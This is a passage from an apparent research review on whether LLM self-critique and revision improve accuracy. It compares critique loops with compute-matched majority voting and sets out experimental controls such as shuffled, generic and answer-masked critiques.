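Self-critique has a better chance of helping on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding suitable values may take a long search, but checking proposed values only requires going through the clauses one at a time.

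Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models 234 such formulas. Each model then reviewed and revised its own solution, with no outside check. The fix and break rates here follow from the shares of changed answers that they report:

| Model | First answer | After revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
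| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The low break rates are what we would expect if the models could tell valid solutions from invalid ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where checking is about as hard as answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 16% of its wrong answers and broke 27% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4% only because it started with more wrong answers than right ones.

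Stav and colleagues also tested for the same pattern on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Two judge models rated how easy each task's answers are to verify, and this rating correlated loosely with the average gain, at 0.65. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues, gained the most at 16.2 points, although the judges rated them only 36 out of 100 for ease of verification. Film recommendations, which are hard to verify and need little reasoning, lost 4.3 points.

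Differences between the prompts somewhat weaken the case for self-critique. For SAT, the first prompt asks for a valid assignment, while the second gives instructions for verifying each clause step by step. On the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt calls the model a "precise short-answer engine", which may discourage it from working the problem out, while the critique prompt asks it to examine the reasoning. Stav and colleagues checked that the later prompts contained no new facts about the task, but advice on how to work can help just as much. A fairer baseline would ask for the solution and the clause-by-clause check in one reply. The SAT results are good evidence that models can check such answers and use the outcome, but weaker evidence that they need a separate round to do so.

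### Writing and other open-ended tasks

Huang and colleagues limited their negative conclusion to reasoning. They accepted that self-critique might work for changing a response's style or making it safer, because a model can often recognise an inappropriate response even when it can't find an error in a proof. Self-Refine's large gain on sentiment reversal fits this, since a model can easily tell whether a review still sounds positive.

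However, requirements of this sort are also easy to put in the first prompt, and Huang and colleagues give a positive tone as one example. A large improvement in tone may mean only that the first prompt was too vague. A fair test would compare the revised answer with a first draft written to the same criteria.

RefineBench includes long essays with detailed marking criteria. On the law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, much more than either gained in mathematics. GPT-5 refined its answers poorly in law and better in mathematics, so law answers are not inherently easier for models to refine.

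A model can also replace a good answer when it has no indication that the answer is good. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and improved.

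Even when a model retries an answer that is known to have failed, it may not use its own advice. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Three judge models marked the questions, and each model then retried only those that had failed. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but it could hardly have fallen, since the questions that had passed were not revised.

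About 85% of the retries that failed again had the same kind of fault as the original attempt. The figure was 84% when the model had first explained its failure and 89% when it was just told to try again. Some of this repetition would be expected if one kind of fault is very common, and the judges agreed only moderately with human markers. Still, explaining the failure first seems to have made little difference to whether the model repeated the same kind of fault.

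### Should the first answer have been right already?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its reasoning doesn't give the right answer at first. They suggest that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives its best answer to that prompt. If so, the model's own critique only adds text, which may steer it away from that answer.

This argument doesn't hold in general, because it would also imply that a chain of thought can't help. A chain of thought is also text that the model supplies to itself, and it plainly helps with mathematics. What a model can work out depends on what it has already written, and once it has written a complete answer, it can do new things, such as test a proposed SAT solution against each clause. Tsui's natural errors are a more direct counterexample. The models caught at least 4.3% of the mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, so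 being able to recognise an error did not guarantee avoiding it.

Training a model on solutions that include reflection can improve its first answers more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection, keeping the number of training tokens equal. The models trained on the most reflective solutions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

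If stronger reasoning models develop in the same way, a separate round of self-critique will find fewer and fewer errors to correct, even where it works well. On the SAT formulas, self-critique worked perfectly for Gemini 3 Pro, but only seven of the model's answers needed repair.

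## Is a revision worth more than another attempt at the same cost?

Self-critique can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of computation. Three rounds of critique and revision take seven model calls. The actor could instead use those calls to solve the bakery problem seven times from scratch and return the most common answer. If that vote does as well as the loop, there is little reason to use critiques.

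An early experiment on debate shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Huang and colleagues ran it with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set, and counted how many responses each method used:

| Responses | Debate | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
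| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The researchers who proposed debate compared it with a vote over three answers, and against that baseline it looks slightly better. When both methods use nine responses, debate scores 5.2 points lower than the vote. In 2024, Snell and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed budget of computation at answer time, including the choice between parallel attempts and sequential revisions.

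### How to match the costs

Counting responses is a rough way to match compute, because a critique may be much shorter than a solution. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) instead counted all the tokens (words and word fragments) each method generated, including those in critiques that the user never sees.

Mirzaei tested Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Over three rounds, Self-Refine generated an average of 2,627 tokens per question, and 66.7% of its final answers were correct.

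To estimate how the accuracy of voting changes with the number of tokens used, Mirzaei sampled 16 independent answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from the 16. A single answer used 536 tokens and was right 67.9% of the time. A vote over all 16 used 8,578 tokens and was right 74.4% of the time. The vote sizes in between form a curve of accuracy against tokens used.

Self-Refine's 2,627 tokens would pay for 4.9 answers. Nobody can hold a vote over 4.9 answers, so Mirzaei drew a straight line between the points for four and six and read off the accuracy at 2,627 tokens, which is 73.0%. The loop is therefore 6.3 points worse than voting at the same cost. (The true curve bends slightly above the straight line, so this method favours the loop a little.)

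A gap of 6.3 points on 150 questions could be due to chance. Both methods answered the same questions, so Mirzaei compared them question by question, which removes the variation from some questions being hard for every method. Resampling the questions 10,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 11.1 points below voting.

The study contains 36 such comparisons. Even if no method really differed from voting, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives. Mirzaei therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, to each combination of model and benchmark. The Self-Refine result is still significant after the correction. With the 3B model on MATH-500, a single greedy answer, for which the model always takes the most probable next token, beat a single sampled answer by 5.7 points, but this difference was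 significant only before the correction.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion against voting

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The two smaller models ran seven methods and the 7B model ran four. After the correction, no method beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and voting beat the other method in ten. In all ten, the model was judging or rewriting its own output.

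In Mirzaei's version of Reflexion, the model labels its own answer correct or incorrect and tries again only if the label is "incorrect". The 1.5B model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so the method never produced more than a single greedy answer. It still scored 3.9 points above voting with the same compute on GSM8K, a difference within the margin of error. With the 3B model, the loop stopped after the first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

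Any loop with its own stopping rule can fail in this way, and the final accuracy alone won't reveal it. To test reflection itself, Mirzaei added a forced version that always reflects and retries three times. The table compares it and Self-Refine with votes of equal cost:

| Model and benchmark | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at its cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
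| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

Self-Refine has the same accuracy as a single greedy answer in five of the six rows. It does worse than voting mainly because the extra tokens it uses don't improve accuracy. In the last row, a single sampled answer was 1.2 points more accurate than the greedy one, and voting added another 5.1 points.

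The critiques probably seldom changed whether an answer was right. Equal accuracies could also arise if revision fixed many answers and broke equally many. But if revision had changed the correctness of 20 answers in each row, with fixes and breaks equally likely, each row would have had less than a one-in-five chance of an exact tie, and ties in five of the six rows would have been very unlikely.

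Forced Reflexion also made some answers worse. Its accuracy is at or below that of the greedy answer in every row. In the last row, it scores 10.1 points below voting, and 3.4 of those points come from those worsened answers.

When Mirzaei corrected for all 36 comparisons, only two of the ten losses remained significant: forced Reflexion with the 7B model on MATH-500, and a method that picks the best of several answers, with the 3B model on the same benchmark. The individual gaps are therefore uncertain, and with 150 questions the study could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points. The evidence that both loops do worse than voting is more convincing, since they fall below it in all six rows, but those rows share models and questions, so they are not six independent confirmations.

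### Picking one of eight answers

A critic's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones can be tested without any revision. Mirzaei had each model write eight answers to a question, read them all and pick the one most likely to be correct, then compared that pick with the most common answer among the eight. Both methods choose from the same answers, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the answer was chosen.

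| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting does clearly better with the two smaller models, and the difference at 7B is small enough to be chance. Part of the problem is that the smaller models tend to choose an answer by its position in the list. One of them picked the first answer about three quarters of the time.

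The gap narrowed mostly because the larger model's pick was more often the majority answer, which doesn't show that larger models judge better or that a still larger one would overtake the count. Mirzaei found that the pick and the majority answer differed on 55 of 150 MATH-500 questions at 1.5B, but on only 24 at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, the 7B model's pick was the right one only a third of the time. That share would have to exceed one half for picking to beat counting.

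I would not extrapolate far from 24 disagreements, and one result points the other way. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method produced a readable answer, using the 7B model to pick an answer scored 2.7 points higher than voting with the same compute, a statistically significant difference.

 The subset leaves out the longer and harder problems, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

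### Limits of the comparison

The limit on answer length also affects the Self-Refine result. Mirzaei capped every generation at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some MATH-500 solutions. This hurts a method that returns a single answer more than it hurts a vote, which can still be correct when a few answers are unfinished. On the 109 questions that every method finished, Self-Refine's deficit with the 7B model shrinks from 6.3 to 4.5 points and falls just short of statistical significance.

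Mirzaei also used only one prompt per method, and a different critique prompt might work better. The models are small and date from 2024, so these data can't show whether a current frontier model would gain more from a revision than from another attempt.

Counting only generated tokens favours the loops, because a critic has to read the answer and a reviser has to read both the answer and the critique, while each vote requires reading only the question. Mirzaei could reconstruct the number of tokens read for the method that picks one of eight answers. Including these tokens widened the method's deficit with the 1.5B model on GSM8K from 7.7 to 9.1 points. Voting is also faster, because a model can write all the answers at once but has to wait for a critique before it can revise.

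In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) count reading against a model's token budget by giving it a fixed window for both what it reads and what it writes. If the window is 1,200 tokens and the question and instructions take up 150, an independent attempt has 1,050 tokens for reasoning. A reviser that also has to read a 300-token draft has 750, and may run out before it reaches an answer.

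Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment compares debate with voting, using five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of window and group size. In question-by-question tests, voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest in the smallest windows and almost vanished in large ones, where reading no longer takes up space needed for reasoning. They also report that self-refinement produces modest gains for the number of tokens it uses.

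### Results in favour of revision

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They compared three, six or nine independent attempts with the same number of sequential steps, instructing the model at each step to review and continue its earlier reasoning. The sequential method was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

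The budgets match only in that each attempt and each step could use up to 4,096 tokens. A hard AIME problem may need more. An independent attempt that reaches the limit stops without an answer, but a sequential step can continue where the last one stopped. The comparison may therefore measure the benefit of finishing a long solution more than that of revising one.

Some of the results fit this explanation. With six independent attempts on AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B scored 40.0%, below the 50.0% of the much smaller Qwen3-30B, which suggests that something other than ability lowered its score. On GPQA-Diamond, where solutions are probably shorter, four of the five models gained only 1.1 to 3.0 points from working in six sequential steps.

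*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also covers AIME 2025, where voting over parallel attempts did better than sequential attempts for all three models: Qwen3-14B, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advantage of working in sequence evidently does not hold for hard mathematics problems in general.

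A loop can also save tokens by stopping early on questions that don't need revision. *CoRefine* (2026) describes one that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. In one test on AIME 2024, it scored 90.0%, against 90.6% for a vote over 20 answers, with about a fifth of the tokens. A comparison at equal token use would be against a vote over about four answers. If voting accuracy had already levelled off by then, the smaller vote would have saved just as many tokens for about the same score.

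The better evidence for CoRefine comes from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. With an 8B DeepSeek model and almost the same number of tokens, its loop scored 11.7 points higher than a vote over 20 answers. The loop uses confidence, which plain voting ignores, so some of this gain may come from stopping at the right time rather than from the revisions.

### Revising first and voting afterwards

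A model can combine revision with voting by revising several answers and then voting over the results. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each question and took each through four rounds, in which the model continued or rewrote its solution, criticised it and corrected it. A vote over the eight corrected answers determined the final answer.

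Voting after revision beat an ordinary vote over eight answers on average for all four models tested, across five mathematics benchmarks. But the ordinary vote takes 8 model calls, while the vote after revision takes 104, with 8 for the first answers and 96 for the revisions. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of samples fixed rather than the computation.

Their computation figures can be used to estimate roughly how many plain answers the same computation would have produced. If one greedy answer takes an eighth of the computation of a vote over eight, the refined version used as much as about 48 plain answers with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and as much as 170 to 275 with the other three models. They did not test a vote of that size. It might not have closed the gap, because voting stops improving once the most common answer is settled, even if that answer is wrong.

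They did test a version without the critique, in which the model rewrites its solution and then corrects it with no comments to go on. Averaging their results over the five benchmarks gives:

| Model | Vote over 8 answers (8 calls) | Revised without critique (72 calls) | Revised with critique (104 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |

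About two thirds of the gain appears without any critique. The remaining third comes with 32 extra calls, so it is not clearly due to the content of the critiques either.

The largest single gain also calls for caution. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model rose from 29.4% with ordinary voting to 58.0%. Its single greedy answers were right only 26.2% of the time, while Mirzaei measured 47.3% for the instruction-tuned 1.5B model on a sample of the same benchmark. Bilal and colleagues may have used the version without instruction tuning. If so, some of the improvement could come from better formatted or more complete answers rather than better reasoning.

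More revision did not reliably raise scores either. On the AMC competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with eight answers revised twice (56 calls) and 37.5% with ten answers revised five times (160 calls). With three answers revised twice (21 calls), it scored 25.0%, below the 27.5% it got from an ordinary vote with 8 calls. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher in that smallest setting than with the ordinary vote, 21.1% to 17.5%. The scores move in steps of about 2.5 points, which suggests a test of only 40 problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

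### A trained critic against three times as many answers

The best case for critique at equal cost comes from a critic that had been trained for the job. Xi and colleagues compared their Critique-RL system with plain voting on MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. Since one pass through the loop takes three calls, they set a vote over K revised answers against a vote over 3K plain ones:

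| Model calls | Vote over revised answers | Vote over plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| 6 | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 65.9% | 56.8% |

The baseline also had some extra training, since its plain answers came from a Qwen2.5-7B actor trained with reinforcement learning. Without a critic, the loop's actor scored 45.7%, lower than the baseline actor's 49.8%.

Xi and colleagues compare methods using the same number of calls, not the same number of tokens, and a critique that checks every step could be longer than a solution. This is unlikely to overturn the result, because a single loop, at 58.4%, beats even the vote over 12 plain answers. It would still be ahead if it used four times as many tokens as the call count implies.

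Xi and colleagues' results probably differ from Mirzaei's because their critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It learned from answer-key rewards and gave the right verdict on 85.2% of MATH answers, whereas Mirzaei's models had no training as judges.

The advantage is less certain to hold with a better actor. Both actors here solved about half of the MATH problems or fewer. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in Mirzaei's study got 66.7% on its sample of MATH-500 with a single greedy answer, and an actor like that leaves a critic fewer mistakes to repair. The comparison also lacks confidence intervals.

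### When there is no majority to count

Voting works only if a program can check whether two answers are the same. Two correct solutions to the bakery problem both end in 6, but two good essays on the same subject will share few sentences. As Mirzaei points out, self-critique may look better on tasks like essay writing partly because voting, its strongest competitor, can't be used there.

The critique-and-revision loop still has to be compared with a baseline that uses the same computation. One option is to have the model write several drafts and choose the best. Another is to have it write a new answer that draws on all the drafts. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested both against Self-Refine in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, with a nominal budget of four model calls per method. The second baseline used three calls for drafts and one for the final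 answer.

These are their results for GPT-4o mini on two tests of conversation and instruction-following, which GPT-4 judged, and on the Python exercises of MBPP:

| Method | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) | MBPP (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 8.95 | 48.0% | 73.2% |
| Self-Refine | 9.02 | 51.6% | 70.6% |
| Choosing a draft | 8.84 | 50.2% | 72.6% |
| Merging drafts | 9.13 | 55.9% | 74.2% |

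Self-Refine improved on the greedy answer in both conversational tests, but merging did better with the same budget. Comparing Self-Refine with the greedy answer alone would have made it look successful. With Llama 3 8B, Self-Refine scored below the greedy answer on all three tests, while merging scored above it on two and matched it on MBPP. For programs, running each draft on test cases gives a stronger baseline, but it uses information from outside the model.

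In both merging and revision, the model reads earlier attempts before it writes the final answer, but merging involves no critique. A gain on essays, such as Claude Opus 4.1's on RefineBench's law questions, would be better evidence that self-critique helps if it were larger than the gain the model could get by merging several drafts at the same cost.

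## How can the effect of a critique's content be separated from that of a second pass?

Comparing methods at equal compute shows whether a critique-and-revision loop is worth running, but not which part of the loop produces the gain. To measure what a critique's content contributes, an experimenter can keep the first answers and the reviser fixed and change only the feedback, as when comparing two critics.

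### Six conditions

Each condition below tests a different explanation for a gain:

| Condition | What the model reads | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | The question only | Another attempt |
| No critique | The question and the first answer | A second look at the earlier working |
| Generic critique | Both, plus the same general advice every time | Fuller instructions |
| Shuffled critique | Both, plus a critique of a different example | The length, style and tone of a critique |
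| Bare verdict | Both, plus the critic's "correct" or "incorrect" | Knowing whether the answer needs to change |
| Matched critique | Both, plus the critique of this answer | The advice itself |

In the bakery problem, the generic critique might be "check every step and use all the information", the shuffled critique might be about a train timetable, and the bare verdict would be "incorrect". Only the matched critique mentions the 30 sold rolls.

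Resampling alone doesn't raise average accuracy, so a fresh sample is mainly useful as a baseline for the fix and break rates. If an actor has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a new attempt fixes 60% of its errors on average, which is more than a loop with a fix rate of 50%.

Results from a shuffled critique, one written for a different answer, are harder to interpret. The critique may mislead the reviser, in which case the gap between matched and shuffled critiques includes the harm done by bad advice as well as the benefit of good advice. It also usually contains a verdict on the other answer. Swapping critiques only between answers with the same verdict avoids the verdict problem, because the reviser still gets the right verdict and loses only the advice.

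A stricter version would use a critique of a different wrong answer to the same question. Suppose another attempt at the bakery problem gave 18 because the actor forgot to divide the rolls into bags. If the critique of that answer helps the reviser correct 16 as much as a critique of 16 does, the critic is supplying a way to solve the problem rather than a diagnosis of the mistake that led to 16.

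### A controlled test on writing

Kim and colleagues ran four of the six conditions on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks on which a judge model scores each response. Qwen3-8B wrote first drafts that averaged 72.33 and then revised them under each condition. The matched critiques came from a critic trained to write feedback that this reviser could use. For the shuffled condition, the researchers reassigned those critiques at random so that no draft kept its own.

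| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Matched critique | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The generic critique is the strongest control, and the matched critique beats it by 2.78 − 1.01 = 1.77 points. About 64% of the gain therefore depends on giving each draft its own critique, and a second pass with general advice would have produced the rest. The matched critique's advantage over the shuffled critique is 2.23 points, but that figure overstates the effect of the content because the shuffled critiques did worse than no critique at all.

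Kim and colleagues did not test a fresh sample here, but the scores of three separate sets of Qwen3-8B's drafts had a standard deviation of only 0.08, so another draft would have scored about the same on average. This small variation also makes 1.77 points look too large to be noise, although the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

The controls matter even more for an untrained critic. Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, raised the score by 1.49 points, only 0.48 more than the generic critique did, so about two thirds of the gain required no specific criticism.

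Essays can't simply be marked right or wrong, but a reader's preference is a rough equivalent. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, a study of financial briefs, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had a language model revise responses using either experts' written critiques or only their votes for the best response. In a blind comparison, 100 other finance professionals rated the two kinds of revision similarly overall. The written critiques led to more substantive financial improvements, while the votes worked better for removing irrelevant material.

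Neither experiment shows how much a critique's content contributes to reasoning accuracy. A reviser can improve an essay slightly by following half of a critique, but half a correction to a maths problem usually leaves the answer wrong. An average writing score also doesn't show how many responses revision made worse.

### Partial controls in maths and code

*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (Su and Su, 2026) compared generic and specific feedback on 200 GSM8K problems, using the same first answers and the same random seed for the revisions. For the specific feedback, a program checked the arithmetic in each answer and reported any false equations to the reviser.

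Of the 200 first answers, 124 were right. After a generic request to review them, 125 were right, because the model corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. With the specific reports, 126 were right, because it corrected five and got three right answers wrong. Specific feedback therefore led to only one more right answer than the generic request. One reason for the small difference is that the program had something to report for only 31 of the 76 wrong answers.

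Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, found a much larger effect. Thirteen open models served both as "students", who answered the questions, and as "teachers", who wrote the critiques. A student had up to ten attempts, and a checker ended the loop at the first right answer. Being asked to try again therefore told the student that its answer was wrong, so every condition included a true verdict. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

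| Benchmark | Retry without feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |

Slightly more than half of the best teacher's gain appears without any feedback. The other 16 or 17 points probably overstate the value of the critiques, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. With 512 problems per benchmark, luck in that choice could add as much as about four points. On Codeforces, the teacher also saw which tests the program had failed.

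Two older experiments found little benefit from detailed feedback. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points shared a colour. A checker either told it to try again, listed the first conflict or listed every conflict. Sampling several colourings and using the checker to pick a valid one was competitive with all three kinds of feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the test to planning and an arithmetic puzzle, and more feedback lowered performance in two of the domains.

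*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that written critiques worked far better than telling the model only that "the answer is wrong". After up to ten attempts, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with critiques, 26.7 points higher than with the verdict alone. On GPQA it reached 96.5% with critiques, 10.6 points higher.

The content of the feedback may explain the disagreement. A list of colour conflicts shows what is wrong with a graph but not how to fix it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the critic had the reference answer and, for AIME and GPQA, a complete solution, so its critiques could include steps the solver had failed to find. The AIME difference is also only eight problems out of 30.

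Comparing only final scores can overstate the effect of a critique if the first answers differ. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write, criticise and revise web pages, and another to write and revise them without critiques. On WebGen-Bench, final accuracy was 38.9% with critiques and 26.7% without. But the first drafts scored 34.2% and 22.6%, so revision added 4.7 points with critiques and 4.1 without. On WebRise, the other benchmark, revision added 2.4 points with critiques and 4.4 without. Training with critiques may have produced the better first drafts, but these figures don't show that reading a critique makes a revision much better.

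### When the critic hands over the answer

A matched critique could beat every control because the critic has solved the problem. If the critique of the bakery answer includes "the correct answer is 6", the reviser only has to copy it.

The critic should therefore also answer the questions by itself. If the actor scores 60%, the loop 66% and the critic alone 70%, using the critic's answers directly would be better. If the critic alone scores only 55%, copying all its answers can't explain the loop's gain.

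Cupiał and colleagues scored their teachers this way and found that better solvers were only somewhat better teachers. The rank correlation between solving and teaching ability was 0.56 on Codeforces and between 0.21 and 0.39 on the other three benchmarks. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the weaker solver was the better teacher. If teachers had mainly passed on answers, we would expect higher correlations, although noise in the scores would also lower them.

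A second test removes the answer from the critique before the reviser reads it. Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct final answer with "[masked]" wherever a text search found it, and *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a similar filter. Such filters leave the intermediate steps, which can still reveal the answer. For example, an instruction to subtract 30 from 48 and divide the result by 3 gives away the answer, 6, without stating it.

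A judge model can look for less obvious leaks. Cupiał and colleagues used one to audit teachers' replies to one student on two benchmarks, and it found leaks in at most 5% of the replies. But a student could receive up to nine replies on a problem, so leaks may have affected more than 5% of the problems. *RealCritic* (2025) uses a judge to catch two other shortcuts: solving the problem before criticising the answer, and finding an error but writing a new solution instead of correcting the faulty reasoning.

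Reporting results with and without the critiques that reveal the answer shows how much those critiques affect the results. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this for human learners. Differences for two of the five feedback features were no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded feedback that revealed the answer. Excluding data also makes real effects harder to detect, so effect sizes should be reported alongside the significance tests.

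### Matching the length

A critique also gives the reviser more text to reason over, and a long critique may contain a complete second attempt at the problem. Kim and colleagues' shuffled critiques are the same texts as the matched ones, so their average length is the same. Their generic critique was a single fixed text, so its length may have differed. In a maths experiment, each answer could receive a shuffled critique of about the same length as the one written for it.

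The reviser's output also needs a length limit, since detailed feedback may prompt a longer solution. Su and Su capped every revision at 1,024 tokens. In another useful control, the reviser writes notes on the problem before revising, and the notes are as long as the critique would have been. If they help as much as the critique, the gain comes from extra reasoning, which the actor can do without a critic. A vote using the same total compute is still the baseline for deciding whether to use the loop.

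### Does the reviser follow the critique?

To find out whether the reviser used the advice, researchers measure adherence, or how closely the revision follows the critique.

For writing tasks, Kim and colleagues had a judge model read the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. The judge rated adherence to the critique, with scores from 1 to 10 for whether the revision addressed the main requests, covered them fully, kept their intended meaning and made more than cosmetic changes. One critique of a martial-arts story asked for specific additions, such as a former rival, and the revision scored 8.75. Another asked the reviser to rework the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together. The reviser adopted only isolated pieces, and the revision scored 3.50.

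A high adherence score doesn't prove that the critique caused the changes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge checked whether revisions of deliberately damaged responses resolved the problem that a piece of feedback described. A large reviser resolved it 95.6% of the time with the feedback and 86.3% without it. For a small reviser, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. The judge should therefore also check the critique against revisions written without it, to give a baseline for adherence.

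In maths, a simpler measure is whether a correct critique changes the next answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare two ways of organising the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 olympiad problems. In one, a pipeline, a reviewer sent comments to a solver. In the other, three copies of the model discussed an answer and all had to approve it.

| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
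|---|---|---|
| Warnings that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but used much less of its advice. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique made this worse. Only 17.5% of useful critiques then changed the answer, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could comply by acknowledging the critique and keeping its answer. These comparisons change the whole procedure, including who approves an answer, so they don't isolate the reviser's tendency to follow advice.

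Some critiques are wrong, so following them more often doesn't always improve the results. When a reviewer mistakenly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, while the group discussion kept it only 71% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how often the reviser changes its answer after correct critiques, incorrect critiques and no critique.

Jiang and colleagues studied failures that remained after ten rounds of feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7 on four benchmarks, a judge model attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the solver not incorporating clear and accurate feedback. Those percentages don't apply to feedback in general, because the sample excluded problems on which the solver had used the feedback successfully.

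### A design for a reasoning benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a critic's advice raises accuracy on a maths benchmark by two percentage points. The actor answers every question once, and the critic writes a verdict and a critique for every answer, right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. The same reviser then works under all six conditions, with the same settings and output limit. One further run uses the matched critique with the answer removed, and another uses the critic as a solver.

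For each condition, the report should give the accuracy, the fix and break rates with the number of answers used to calculate them, the share of answers that changed, and the number of tokens read and written. It should also give the accuracy of the critic's verdicts and the share of critiques that reveal the answer.

The main test compares the matched critique, with the answer removed, against the no-critique, generic, shuffled and bare-verdict conditions. The claim that the critique's content helps requires the matched critique to beat all four, so the researcher can test each comparison at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons.

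The comparisons should be paired, because every condition uses the same questions. Su and Su's experiment shows how this works. Besides the full reports of false equations, they tested a filtered version that left out equations the answer had only quoted or already rejected, along with unclear cases. The final results on the 200 questions were:

| | Right with filtered reports | Wrong with filtered reports |
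|---|---|---|
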